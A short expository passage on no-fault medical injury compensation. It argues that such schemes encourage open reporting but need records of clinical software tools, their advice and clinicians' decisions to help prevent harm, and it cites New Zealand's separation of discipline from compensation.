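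No-fault compensation removes one reason for staff to stay silent, so supporters expect more open reporting. It also gives patients a reason to come forward, so one agency may see similar injuries from many hospitals. But the agency can pay a claim without finding out whether software contributed. To make claims useful for prevention, it would need to record the tool and version used, the tool's advice, and the clinician's decisions before and after seeing that advice. New Zealand handles complaints and professional discipline separately from compensation, so a country can adopt a no-fault scheme and still hold reckless clinicians to account.
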